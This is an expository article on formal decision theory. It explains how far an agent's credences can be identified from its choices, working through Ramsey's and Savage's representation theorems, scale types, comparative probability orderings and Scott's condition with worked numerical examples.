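# How much of an agent's credences can be identified from its choices

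## Credences, choices and what identification means

A credence is a degree of belief. Someone who expects rain and thinks snow barely possible has a high credence in rain and a low one in snow. Decision theorists usually write credences as numbers from 0 (no confidence) to 1 (certainty). As Schwarz remarks in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, there are no such numbers in people's heads, just as there is no number of kilograms inside a chunk of iron. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have therefore tried to infer credences from agents' choices. They disagree about how much can be inferred this way, and about whether there are any further facts about an agent's credences that choices can't reveal.

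Suppose an agent can choose one of two free tickets. One pays $10 if it rains tomorrow, and the other pays $10 if it snows. The agent takes the rain ticket. To infer that it is more confident in rain than in snow, we have to assume that it wants the $10, wants it as much in rain as in snow, and weighs prizes by their likelihood when choosing. An agent that expects to be stranded in snow with nothing to spend money on might take the rain ticket while thinking snow more likely. Even if the assumptions hold, we can't tell from this choice how much more confident the agent is in rain, because credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.4 in snow would lead to the same choice as 0.9 and 0.01.

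Further choices narrow down the agent's credences. Suppose we raise the snow prize and the agent becomes indifferent between the tickets at $30. If $30 is worth three times as much to the agent as $10, its credence in rain is three times its credence in snow. Suppose the same happens with a ticket on dry weather, and that tomorrow will bring exactly one of rain, snow and dry weather. The three credences must sum to 1, so they are 0.6 for rain, 0.2 for snow and 0.2 for dry weather.

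### States, acts and expected utility

Most work on the question uses a framework that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. A *state* is a way the world might be, outside the agent's control. Here the states are rain, snow and dry, and exactly one of them occurs. An *event* is a set of states, so "rain or snow" is an event with two members. A *consequence* is what the agent ends up with. An *act* assigns a consequence to every state. The rain ticket is the act that gives $10 in rain, $0 in snow and $0 in dry weather.

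Expected utility theory ranks acts with two functions. The probability function *p* gives each state a number for the agent's credence in it, and the utility function *u* gives each consequence a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an act *f* is the sum, over all states *s*, of credence times utility:

EU(*f*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*))

The agent prefers *f* to *g* exactly when EU(*f*) is greater than EU(*g*).

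In an example from *Decision Theory*, Thoma considers whether to spend a year living on a boat. There are two possible states: the boat is seaworthy or it isn't. Life on a sound boat has utility 200 for her, life on a storm-damaged one 20, and staying at home 100 in either state. If her credence that the boat is seaworthy is 0.5, living on it has expected utility 0.5 · 200 + 0.5 · 20 = 110. This is more than the 100 from staying at home, so she should go.

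In the reverse problem, an observer knows her utilities, sees her move onto the boat and wants to infer her credence *p* that it is seaworthy. The move maximises expected utility only if 200*p* + 20(1 − *p*) is at least 100, so all the observer learns is that *p* is at least 4/9. The bound depends on the utilities. If a damaged boat had utility −100 for her, the same move would mean that *p* was at least 2/3.

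### Choices and preferences

A *representation theorem* proves that if an agent's preferences over acts meet certain conditions, some probability function and some utility function reproduce those preferences through a formula such as the one above. An agent weakly prefers one act to another if it finds the first at least as good as the second. Its preferences must be *complete*, meaning that of any two acts it weakly prefers at least one to the other, and *transitive*, meaning that if it weakly prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h*, it weakly prefers *f* to *h*.

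No record of behaviour comes close to giving such an ordering. With only three states and the three consequences $0, $10 and $20, there are 27 acts and 351 pairs of acts to compare, and each observed choice covers one pair. Savage's theorem requires infinitely many states, and it also requires acts that nobody could offer. For every consequence, there must be an act that brings it about in every state, including, in Thoma's example, an act that makes her very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow.

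A choice also differs from a preference. Many economists count an agent as preferring *x* to *y* just when it chose *x* while *y* was available. Thoma reports that philosophers usually reject this definition, because it stops preferences from explaining choices and makes it impossible to choose against a preference. They treat a preference as a disposition to choose, or as a judgement that one option is more worth choosing. Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, allows at most that choices are defeasible evidence of preferences. An agent that is indifferent between two tickets will still take one of them, without preferring it.

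The gap matters for a dispute about what the theorems achieve. David Lewis argued that all the facts about what an agent perceives and chooses will fit radically different systems of belief and desire. The theorems of Ramsey and Savage seem to yield a single system. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, sides with Lewis and finds no real conflict, because "choices" means one thing in Lewis's argument and another in the usual reading of the theorems. The rain ticket illustrates the difference. An observer sees a hand taking a piece of paper. To enter this into Savage's framework, the observer has to describe it as the act that yields $10 in rain and nothing otherwise. That description captures what the agent chose only if the agent believes the ticket will pay out that way, so the observer has to assume one of the agent's beliefs before deriving any credences.

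### What "unique" leaves open

An expected utility description of preferences consists of credences, utilities and a *combination rule*, the formula that turns the other two into a ranking of acts. An observer who gets one part wrong will usually get another wrong to compensate.

The price an agent will pay for a bet depends on its utilities as well as its credences. A classical proposal equates an agent's credence in rain with the highest price, in pounds, that it would pay for a bet worth £1 if it rains. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* rejects this proposal, partly because most people value an extra pound less the more they already have. One of its exercises describes an agent with £1 in total, a credence of 1/2 in rain, and a utility equal to the logarithm of its wealth. The agent should decline the bet at 40 pence, even though the expected payoff is 50 pence. The most it should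 pay is about 38 pence. Treating that price as the agent's credence would give 0.38 instead of 0.5, an error due entirely to a mistake about the utility of money.

The combination rule leaves slack too. Multiply every credence by ten, keep the utilities, and every expected utility is ten times what it was, so the ranking of acts stays the same. Other changes to the credences need a different rule to go with them, and Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that such rules are available. Elliott's manuscript *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* accordingly puts "unique" in quotation marks. When a theorem yields a unique probability function, no *other probability function* gives the same preferences when combined, by the expected utility formula, with a utility function of the ordinary kind. Drop any of those restrictions and there are rivals. (The credences multiplied by ten don't refute the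 theorem, since they sum to 10 and so aren't probabilities.)

### Scales

Different numbers can describe the same fact. For example, a table 2 metres long is about 79 inches long. Measurement theorists classify quantities by which changes of number leave the described facts the same.

| Scale | Changes that make no difference | What all versions agree on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any that keeps the order | order | sticks ranked from shortest to longest |
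| Interval | multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | ratios of differences | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | multiplying by a positive number | ratios | length in metres or inches |
| Absolute | none | everything | the number of people in a room |

Elliott illustrates the interval scale with weather records. Australia's hottest recorded temperature, 50.7 °C, is more than double Antarctica's, 19.8 °C. In Fahrenheit the figures are 123 and 68, and the first is less than double the second, so it is meaningless to call one record twice as hot as the other. But on both scales the Australian record lies just over halfway from the freezing point of water to its boiling point, because converting between the scales preserves ratios of differences. Converting lengths also preserves ratios of the lengths themselves, so two metres is twice one metre in inches too.

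The type of scale depends on which relations the numbers have to represent. If people could only hold sticks side by side and see which was longer, any numbers in the right order would do. If they can also lay sticks end to end, the numbers have to add up as the lengths do, which makes their ratios meaningful.

Utilities in expected utility theory, like temperatures, have an arbitrary zero and unit. If we double all the utilities in the boat example and add 50, the boat has expected utility 270 against 250 for home, so the choice doesn't change. The bound on Thoma's credence also stays at 4/9, because it is a ratio of differences in utility: the gap between home and a damaged boat divided by the gap between a sound boat and a damaged one.

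If the utilities and the expected utility formula stay fixed, the only change to an agent's credences that is sure to leave its choices the same is multiplying them all by the same positive number. Credences are like lengths in this respect, and giving certainty the number 1 only sets the unit. Whether credences have this much structure in themselves is disputed, but the formula certainly uses more than their order. In Elliott's example, an agent chooses between a bet that pays $1 if some proposition is true and a bet that pays $2 if it is false. If utility is proportional to money, an agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 should take the $2 bet (0.8 against 0.6), while an agent with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 should take the $1 bet (0.7 against 0.6). The two agents choose differently even though both think the proposition more likely true than false.

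### Identification

Given some of an agent's choices or preferences and some assumptions about the agent, a description of its credences, utilities and decision rule is *admissible* if it satisfies the assumptions and reproduces those choices or preferences. The choices or preferences *identify* a feature of the agent's credences, under those assumptions, when all admissible descriptions agree on that feature.

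Apply this to the tickets. Assume expected utility, a utility for money that is the same in every state, and more money always better. The rain ticket then has expected utility

*u*($0) + *p*(rain) · [*u*($10) − *u*($0)]

and the snow ticket has the same with *p*(snow) in place of *p*(rain). A preference for the rain ticket therefore identifies the order of the two credences, whatever the utilities of $0 and $10 may be. The ratio takes more. Indifference between $10 on rain and $30 on snow means that

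*p*(rain) / *p*(snow) = [*u*($30) − *u*($0)] / [*u*($10) − *u*($0)]

which equals 3 if utility is proportional to money. Suppose instead that all one knows is that each further dollar is worth less to the agent than the one before. Then the ratio lies somewhere between 1 and 3, and the choices identify these bounds but no number within them. Let the value of money vary with the weather, and even the order goes. A strict preference for the rain ticket would then identify little more than that the agent doesn't give rain a credence of zero.

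Identification can fail because too few choices have been observed, or because even a complete record of choices would fit more than one set of credences. Thoma's move onto the boat leaves her credence anywhere from 4/9 to 1, and her choices among other acts could narrow that range. But for the agent for whom the value of money depends on the weather, two descriptions with different credences may agree on every pair of acts in the complete ordering. Only another assumption, or evidence other than choices, can then distinguish them.

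Stronger assumptions always let an observer identify at least as much as weaker ones, so strong identification results call for some suspicion. Elliott warns that some impressive uniqueness results may reflect little besides demanding conditions on the preferences, or an arbitrary restriction to one numerical format. If an assumption is false of the agent, an observer who relies on it can attribute to the agent a precise credence that the agent doesn't have.

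### Realism and constructivism

Decision theorists disagree about a separate question, whether there is anything behind preferences for choices to reveal. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* distinguishes two views by the direction of explanation between credences and preferences. *Constructivists* take preferences as basic and regard a probability function as a way of describing the patterns in them. *Realists* hold that credences are psychologically real, don't reduce to preferences, and help to cause them. According to Thoma, Savage presented his theory in the constructivist manner. She notes that, on this view, an agent whose preferences violate the axioms has no probabilities or utilities.

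In 2007, Eriksson and Hájek described a Zen monk who is indifferent between all consequences and therefore between all acts. Every probability function fits the monk's preferences when paired with a utility function that values everything equally, so those preferences identify nothing about the monk's credences. Yet it seems that the monk could still be fairly sure of rain, and that a second such monk could be fairly sure of snow. A realist can accept this, but a constructivist has to deny that the two monks differ in their credences, which is a serious problem for constructivism.

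Elliott takes the realist side and adds that the theorems are neutral. We can measure mass and velocity together through the momentum they determine without concluding that mass depends on momentum for its existence. Likewise, a proof that constructs credences from preferences doesn't show that the credences depend on the preferences. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, go further and deny that representation theorems can characterise credences and utilities at all. Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* defends a version of the approach that takes probabilities and utilities as given and derives norms of choice from them.

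Constructivists and realists disagree about what a failure of identification means. Suppose an agent's complete preferences fit both a credence of 0.6 in rain and a credence of 0.3. For a constructivist, there is no further fact about which credence the agent has, and the two numbers are different ways of describing the same preferences. A realist may hold that one of them is wrong and look for other evidence, such as how the agent's confidence changes when it sees the clouds.

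## How Ramsey and Savage recover credences from preferences

A preference between two gambles depends both on how likely the agent thinks the outcomes are and on how much it wants the prizes. To recover the agent's credences, an observer has to separate these influences. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926 and published after his death, Frank Ramsey measures the agent's utilities first and calculates its credences from them. In his 1954 book, Savage gets the credences first, from the agent's preferences about which events to bet on.

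### Ramsey's method

Ramsey only sketched his method. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley 2004) and *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality* (Elliott 2017) fill in much of the reasoning he left out.

The observer first looks for an event H, such as a coin landing heads, to which the agent assigns credence 1/2. Suppose the agent prefers a laptop to a pencil, but is indifferent between "laptop if H, pencil if not" and "pencil if H, laptop if not". If it thought H more likely than not, it would prefer the first gamble, and if less likely, the second. So its credence in H must be 1/2. The observer only needs to know that the agent prefers the laptop, not by how much.

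The observer can use H to compare differences in utility. Suppose the agent is indifferent between "*a* if H, *d* if not" and "*b* if H, *c* if not". Both halves of each gamble have the same weight, so *u*(*a*) + *u*(*d*) = *u*(*b*) + *u*(*c*). Rearranging gives *u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*) = *u*(*c*) − *u*(*d*), which means *a* is better than *b* by exactly as much as *c* is better than *d*.

This is enough to build a scale. Give the laptop a utility of 10 and the pencil 0. Anything the agent finds as good as "laptop if H, pencil if not" has a utility of 5. Something halfway between that and the laptop has a utility of 7.5, and something halfway between 5 and 7.5 has 6.25. By continuing to halve the gaps, the observer can find the utility of any other prize as precisely as necessary. Suppose a phone has a utility of 7.

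Now take any event E, such as rain tomorrow, and suppose the agent finds the phone exactly as good as "laptop if E, pencil if not". Writing *a* for the laptop, *b* for the pencil and *c* for the phone, expected utility theory gives

*u*(*c*) = *p*(E) · *u*(*a*) + (1 − *p*(E)) · *u*(*b*)

and therefore

*p*(E) = (*u*(*c*) − *u*(*b*)) / (*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)) = (7 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.7

Like the bound in the boat example, this is a ratio of utility differences, so the choice of scale does not affect it.

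The method corrects the error of reading credences off betting prices. The agent described earlier, with £1, a credence of 1/2 in rain and logarithmic utility, would pay at most 38 pence for a bet that pays £1 if it rains. At that price it ends up with about £1.62 if it wins and £0.62 if it loses, and it keeps £1 if it declines. The logarithms of these amounts are about 0.48, −0.48 and 0. Ramsey's formula gives 0.48/0.96 = 0.5, which is the agent's credence.

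### What Ramsey presupposes

Ramsey assumed from the start that the agent maximises expected utility. He knew this was false in general and called it a useful approximation. Elliott interprets the assumption as covering only preferences that people form after deliberate reflection, when they are neither drunk nor distressed. This reading makes the assumption more plausible, but it prevents an observer from applying the method to every choice.

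The formula also assumes that an agent's credences in an event and its negation sum to 1, since it uses 1 − *p*(E) for the credence in not-E. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* notes that Ramsey has to presuppose this. Without it, an indifference gives one equation with two unknowns. Giving the pencil a utility of 0 removes the second unknown from the equation, but the result then depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in E and 0.2 in not-E, and values a gamble by multiplying each credence by the utility of its prize and adding the results. It values "laptop if E, pencil if not" at 6, so it should prefer this gamble to a sure prize with a utility of 5. If we add 10 to every utility, the gamble is worth 0.6 · 20 + 0.2 · 10 = 14 and the sure prize is worth 15, so the ranking reverses even though nothing about the agent has changed. Ramsey's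 assumption avoids this problem, but the method then can't measure credences that violate it.

The method also requires some constraint on how the agent treats different prizes. Suppose one measurement gives a credence of 0.7 in E. The agent should then find a gamble that yields a prize worth 6 if E is true and a prize worth 2 if E is false exactly as good as a prize worth 4.8. If it finds the gamble as good as a prize worth 4 instead, this second measurement gives a credence of 0.5, and the method has failed to find a single credence in E.

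An agent can pass these tests without its credences being probabilities. In *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, Elliott proves a version of Ramsey's theorem in which credences lie between 0 and 1, and credences in an event and its negation sum to 1, but little else constrains them. An agent could have credences of 0.5 in rain, 0.2 in snow and 0.1 in dry weather, while being certain that exactly one of these will occur. Elliott welcomes this because he wants a theory of measurement that also covers imperfect reasoners. Ramsey used more complicated gambles to argue that credences obey the whole probability calculus. Bradley finds that Ramsey's proof needs an assumption that contradicts the rest of Ramsey's framework. Bradley repairs the proof by assuming that for any propositions P and Q, there is some further circumstance that would make P exactly as good as Q.

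### Events that don't matter in themselves

The event H must not affect how much the agent values the prizes. Ramsey called such events *ethically neutral*. Elliott gives an example in which the prizes are a puppy and a kitten. Let H be the proposition that puppies spread disease but kittens don't. An agent could have a credence of 1/2 in H and still prefer "kitten if H, puppy if not" to "puppy if H, kitten if not", because the second gamble delivers a puppy exactly when puppies are dangerous. An observer who treated H as neutral would misjudge the agent's credence.

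It's hard to find an event that is neutral in every possible situation. Jordan Howard Sobel objected that even the question of whether the politician Dan Quayle has an odd or even number of hairs on his head matters to someone who has bet on it. Elliott replies that Ramsey only compares worlds that are alike in all other basic respects, including the payouts of bets. But this reply depends on logical atomism, a doctrine few philosophers accept today, which says that the world consists of basic facts, each of which could be different while all the others stay the same.

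Bradley accepts events that are very nearly neutral, such as a dust storm on Mars, which he says makes no difference to any of his earthly concerns. Elliott's later version does not require neutrality. Each prize already includes whether the relevant event occurs, and the observer compares gambles whose prizes are equally good instead of swapping the same prizes. For example, getting a healthy puppy when H is true might be as good as getting an ordinary puppy when H is false.

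Most of Ramsey's gambles are impossible to offer in practice. He imagined an experimenter who persuades the subject that he has "the power of the Almighty". Richard Jeffrey, who later developed a rival decision theory, objected that anyone who believed this would already have changed their credences. Bradley replies that we can ask the subject what it would prefer if the gambles were reliable. This seems to me a sound defence of the measurement, but the observer now relies on the subject's reports about its preferences instead of its choices. Bradley accepts that such questions only make sense for agents that can reflect and communicate.

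### Savage's method

Savage begins with bets like the rain and snow tickets. He defines an agent as at least as confident in E as in F when, for any prizes *a* and *b* such that it prefers *a* to *b*, it weakly prefers "*a* if E, *b* if not" to "*a* if F, *b* if not". This definition doesn't use utilities, so the observer only has to know which prize the agent prefers.

The definition works only if the agent's bets are consistent with one another. Savage's first six postulates ensure this and make the events numerous enough to yield exact probabilities.

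| Postulate | What it requires | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Preferences over acts are complete and transitive. | It puts all bets in one ranking. |
| P2 | Where two acts have the same consequences, changing those consequences in the same way for both doesn't affect which act the agent prefers. | It lets the observer ignore whatever two acts have in common. |
| P3 | If one consequence is better than another, it is also better within any event that makes a difference to the agent's preferences. | It keeps the ranking of prizes the same across events. |
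| P4 | The event the agent prefers to bet on doesn't depend on the prizes, as long as winning is better than losing. | It makes "more likely" independent of the stakes. |
| P5 | The agent strictly prefers some consequence to another. | It provides prizes worth betting for, and excludes the Zen monk. |
| P6 | If the agent strictly prefers one act to another, then for any consequence, the states divide into finitely many events so small that substituting the consequence in either act on any one of them preserves the preference. | It makes the events fine-grained enough to fix numbers. |

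A seventh postulate extends the theorem to acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

P2 makes the ordering of events behave like an ordering of probabilities. Suppose the agent prefers a ticket that pays $10 if it rains to one that pays $10 if it snows. Both tickets pay nothing in dry weather. If we change both to also pay $10 in dry weather, P2 implies that the agent still prefers the first, so it is more confident in "rain or dry" than in "snow or dry". In general, adding the same event to both sides preserves the comparison if the event overlaps with neither side, just as adding the same number to both sides preserves an inequality.

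Baccelli and Hartmann say in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage used one informal idea to motivate both P2 and P3. The idea is that if you would prefer *f* to *g* on learning that E is true, and also on learning that E is false, you should prefer *f* to *g* without knowing whether E is true. They note that he scarcely returned to this idea once he had the two formal postulates.

### From an ordering to numbers

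P6 is violated whenever there are only finitely many states. Suppose the only states are rain, snow and dry weather, and the agent's credences in them are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The agent prefers a ticket that pays $10 in snow to getting nothing. P6 then requires that the states can be divided into events so unlikely that the agent would still prefer the snow ticket to a $10 ticket on any single one of them. Each event would therefore have to be less likely than snow. No such division exists, because every event contains at least one of the three states, and none of them is less likely than snow.

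We could split each state in four by adding the results of two coin tosses. The most likely of the twelve new states, such as rain and two heads, then have a credence of 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 for snow. But the same problem returns for a ticket on snow and two heads. If there are finitely many states, at least one of those the agent doesn't rule out is no more likely than any of the others, and a bet on it violates P6. So P6 requires infinitely many states.

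A long series of coin tosses shows how such fine divisions determine an agent's credences. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose the agent finds them all equally likely and would rather bet on rain than on any 614 of them, but would rather bet on any 615 than on rain. Its credence in rain is then between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or roughly between 0.5996 and 0.6006. Twenty tosses would narrow the range to about one millionth. Savage doesn't assume a coin, but P6 guarantees divisions just as fine, and exactly one probability function satisfies all the resulting bounds.

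Savage derives utilities after credences. Suppose the agent finds the phone exactly as good as "laptop if E, pencil if not", and its credence in E is 0.7. Then the phone's utility is 7 on a scale where the pencil is 0 and the laptop is 10. Ramsey used the same equation to solve for the credence instead. Savage's derivation of utilities relied on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of gambles with given probabilities, but Gaifman and Liu derived them without it. Savage also assumed that, for every consequence, there is an act that yields it in every state. Gaifman and Liu showed that, for acts with finitely many outcomes, two such acts are enough, provided the agent isn't indifferent between them.

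### What the order of construction changes

Because Ramsey measures utilities first, he needs a rich set of consequences. For any two consequences of unequal value, his axioms require a third exactly halfway between them in value, so there must be infinitely many. Savage instead needs a rich set of states. He derives the agent's credences entirely from how the agent ranks events by likelihood, whereas Ramsey's method can find exact credences even when several probability functions fit that ranking.

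When richness fails, an agent's preferences can still put bounds on its credences. If no available prize is exactly as good as "laptop if E, pencil if not", but the agent ranks the gamble below a prize worth 8 and above one worth 6, Ramsey's formula still puts its credence in E between 0.6 and 0.8. Elliott stresses this against critics who write as though preferences that don't fix a unique credence give no information about it.

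The two systems also serve different purposes. Bradley argues that Ramsey wanted to measure credences, not to justify expected utility theory. Some of Ramsey's axioms have little appeal unless one already accepts that theory. Savage meant his postulates to be plausible as requirements of rationality, and defenders of his approach have used them to challenge opponents. *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts that the statistician Dennis Lindley demanded that non-Bayesians say which axioms they reject.

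P6 is a reasonable answer to Lindley, because it isn't irrational to distinguish only finitely many states. Soon after Savage's book appeared, Suppes argued in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making* that postulates strong enough to guarantee satisfactory measures of probability and utility would hardly ever all be plain requirements of rationality. Bradley objects to the framework itself, which gives each consequence the same value in every state, even though hot chocolate is better on a cold evening than on a hot afternoon.

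### Using known chances

In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann proposed a third route, which combines two ways of describing a gamble. Healy compares the two in *ExpEcon Methods*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern describe a gamble as a lottery with known probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $1 and a 25% chance each of $2 and $3. Savage describes it as an act, with no probabilities given. In Anscombe and Aumann's framework, an act assigns a *lottery* to each state, as in a bet on a horse race in which the winner gets a spin of a roulette wheel instead of a fixed prize.

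Preferences among the lotteries reveal the agent's utilities. If the agent finds the phone exactly as good as a 70% chance of the laptop and a 30% chance of the pencil, the phone's utility is 7. The observer then looks for the lottery between the laptop and the pencil that the agent finds exactly as good as "laptop if E, pencil if not". If that lottery gives a 70% chance of the laptop, the agent's credence in E is 0.7. The roulette wheel replaces Savage's infinitely many states, and two prizes are enough to measure credences because the chances of winning them can vary continuously.

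This method is much simpler than Ramsey's or Savage's, but the observer has to know some of the agent's credences in advance. The agent must believe the stated chances and treat a 70% chance on the wheel just like a credence of 0.7 in rain. It must also value the lotteries the same whichever state occurs.

Other theorems allow finitely many states without using known chances. Gul's *Savage's theorem with a finite number of states* (1992) contains one, and Abdellaoui and Wakker's *Savage for dummies and experts* (2020) contains another. Such theorems typically get the richness they need from the consequences, for example by allowing every sum of money within some range as a prize.

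### What the uniqueness clause claims

If an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's postulates, there is exactly one probability function *p* that reproduces them when combined with some utility function *u* by the expected utility formula. The utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The proof considers only probability functions and shows that exactly one of them fits the preferences. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum, quoted in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, warns that the phrase "there exists a unique probabilistic credence distribution" is easily misread as saying that only one set of credences of any kind fits, and that this set turns out to be probabilistic.

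This restriction to probability functions requires credences to be additive, never negative, and equal to 1 for certainty. Additivity isn't an arbitrary choice if we keep the expected utility formula, because it follows from that formula. Suppose a ticket has a utility of 10 in rain or snow and 0 in dry weather. We can calculate its value as 10 times the credence in "rain or snow", or as 10 times the credence in rain plus 10 times the credence in snow. Since it's the same ticket, the two results must agree, so the credence in "rain or snow" must equal the credence in rain plus the credence in snow.

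The other two properties are partly conventional. Multiplying every credence by ten leaves the ranking of acts the same. So does changing 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to −0.6, −0.2 and −0.2, if we also reverse the sign of every utility, because the two sign changes cancel when credence is multiplied by utility. P3 rules out mixtures of positive and negative credences, but it allows either sign. Savage's uniqueness claim is therefore that any two credence functions that reproduce the preferences by the expected utility formula differ only by a constant multiple. The claim doesn't cover functions that reproduce the preferences by a different formula, or utilities that vary from state to state.

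Elliott's version of Ramsey's theorem leaves even less freedom, since only one credence function of any kind fits the agent's preferences. Multiplying a credence of 0.7 in E by ten would give not-E a weight of 1 − 7 = −6 in Ramsey's formula and change the ranking of gambles. Ramsey gets this extra precision by writing the number 1 into the formula, not by observing anything more about the agent.

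Neither kind of uniqueness shows that the function represents what the agent believes. Savage dealt with this by defining an agent as at least as confident in E as in F exactly when it is at least as willing to stake a desirable prize on E as on F. A realist can't accept this as a definition, but *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* suggests using it as an assumption instead. Savage's probabilities then reflect the agent's actual order of confidence, whereas without the assumption they might only summarise a pattern in its preferences.

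## When the ordering of events fixes the numbers

Savage derives an agent's credences from only its ranking of bets on events. Each comparison in the ranking shows which of two events the agent finds more likely, but not by how much. Together, the comparisons can still determine exact numbers. Whether they do depends on which events the agent compares and how many of them it finds equally likely.

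### Choices between two prizes

Suppose the only consequences are a laptop and a pencil, and the agent prefers the laptop. Every act is then a bet on an event, the set of states in which the act gives the laptop rather than the pencil. With three states there are eight such bets, including one that always wins and one that always loses. As with the rain and snow tickets, an agent that maximises expected utility weakly prefers a bet on E to a bet on F exactly when *p*(E) is at least *p*(F). Its full set of preferences over acts and its ordering of events by likelihood therefore determine each other.

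So if two probability functions order the events the same way, an agent's choices between these acts can't show which one describes its credences. For example, credences of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04 in rain, snow and dry weather produce the same ranking of the eight bets as credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding consequences makes no difference if the agent finds each of them exactly as good as the laptop or exactly as good as the pencil.

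### Orderings that fit no probabilities

Some orderings of events don't fit any probability function. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti listed conditions that an ordering must meet to fit one. The agent must be more confident in a certain event than in an impossible one, and at least as confident in any event as in an impossible one. Its comparisons must be complete and transitive. Finally, adding the same event to both sides of a comparison must not change the result, as long as the added event overlaps with neither side. De Finetti conjectured that any ordering meeting these conditions fits some probability function.

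As Konek recounts in *Comparative Probabilities*, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted the conjecture in 1959 with an example that has five states. Suppose five horses run a race, exactly one of them wins, and an agent has these preferences among tickets that all pay the same prize:

| The agent prefers a ticket on | to a ticket on |
|---|---|
| horse 4 | horses 1 and 3 |
| horses 2 and 3 | horses 1 and 4 |
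| horses 1 and 5 | horses 3 and 4 |
| horses 1, 3 and 4 | horses 2 and 5 |

A probability function that fits the top three rows has to satisfy

*p*(4) > *p*(1) + *p*(3)

*p*(2) + *p*(3) > *p*(1) + *p*(4)

*p*(1) + *p*(5) > *p*(3) + *p*(4)

If we add the three inequalities and cancel the terms that appear on both sides, we get *p*(2) + *p*(5) > *p*(1) + *p*(3) + *p*(4). The bottom row requires the opposite, so no probability function fits all four preferences.

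The agent's ranking of all 32 sets of horses can still meet every one of de Finetti's conditions. To construct such a ranking, we can start by giving horses 1 to 5 the weights 0.9, 2, 2.9, 3.9 and 6, and ranking the sets by total weight. This initial ranking meets the conditions because dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities. It agrees with the top three rows of the table, but it puts horses 2 and 5 (total weight 8) above horses 1, 3 and 4 (total weight 7.7). Swapping those two sets keeps the ranking transitive, because no other set weighs between 7.7 and 8. The condition about adding events doesn't apply to this pair, because the two sets have no horse in common and there is no sixth horse to add to both.

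We can see what has gone wrong by counting tickets. The four tickets in the left column of the table cover horses 1, 3 and 4 twice each and horses 2 and 5 once each, and so do the four in the right column. Whichever horse wins, someone who holds all the left tickets has as many winning tickets as someone who holds all the right ones, yet the agent prefers every ticket on the left to the one beside it on the right.

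In 1964 the logician Dana Scott turned this observation into a general condition. It concerns two equally long lists of events, in which an event may appear more than once, that are certain to contain equally many true events. If the agent finds every event in the first list at least as likely as its counterpart in the second, it must not find any of them strictly more likely. Scott proved that a complete ordering of finitely many events fits some probability function exactly when it meets this condition and ranks certain, possible and impossible events as de Finetti required. Transitivity and the condition about adding events then follow. The lists can be of any length, so *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) describes the condition as an infinite list of axioms.

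Scott's proof is geometrical and treats each comparison as a gamble. If the agent is at least as confident in X as in Y, the gamble is to receive a ticket on X and hand over a ticket on Y. Any probability function that fits the ordering must give this gamble, and any combination of such gambles, an expected value of at least zero. Gambles in which the agent gives up the more likely ticket must have a negative expected value, and so must their mixtures. Each gamble can be plotted as a point, with one coordinate for its payoff in each state. If the ordering meets Scott's condition, the acceptable and unacceptable gambles form two regions that don't overlap. A flat surface can then separate them, and its tilt gives the probabilities of the states.

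### Orderings that fit many probability functions, and orderings that fit one

The proof guarantees that a separating surface exists, but the surface can often be tilted and still separate. Konek describes a game show contestant who has to guess which of three doors hides a car. Her only opinions are that the car is more likely to be behind door *a* than door *b*, more likely to be behind *b* than *c*, and possibly behind *c*. It follows only that her credence is above 1/3 in *a*, below 1/2 in *b* and below 1/3 in *c*.

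Suppose she also thinks that the car is as likely to be behind *a* as behind one of the other two doors. Her ordering is now complete, and *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* uses it to show how much a complete ordering can leave undetermined in her credences. Her credence in *a* must be 1/2, because she considers *a* and its negation equally likely. Her other two credences add up to 1/2, and *b* is likelier than *c*, so her credence in *b* is strictly between 1/4 and 1/2.

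The ordering doesn't narrow this range any further. Write *x* for her credence in *b*. The events then have the following probabilities, from the most to the least likely: 1 for all three doors, 1/2 + *x* for *a* or *b*, 1 − *x* for *a* or *c*, 1/2 both for *a* and for *b* or *c*, *x* for *b*, 1/2 − *x* for *c*, and 0 for the impossible event. The order is the same for every *x* between 1/4 and 1/2. Elliott's manuscript gives three examples:

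| Credence in *a* | Credence in *b* | Credence in *c* | Ratio of *b* to *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 2 |
| 4/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 5/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 | 4 |

Three contestants with these credences would make the same choice between any two bets on the doors if both bets offered the same prize, but their choices could differ if the prizes differed in size. Choices between bets with the same prize identify the credence in *a* exactly, but only place bounds on the credences in *b* and *c*.

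Other finite orderings fit only one probability function, which Elliott calls *ordinally determined*. Suppose there are four states, and the agent finds states 2, 3 and 4 equally likely. If it finds state 1 exactly as likely as the other three together, state 1 has a probability of 1/2 and the others have 1/6 each. If it instead finds state 1 exactly as likely as states 2 and 3 together, the four probabilities are 2*y*, *y*, *y* and *y*, where *y* is the probability of state 2. They add up to 1, so *y* is 1/5 and state 1 has a probability of 2/5.

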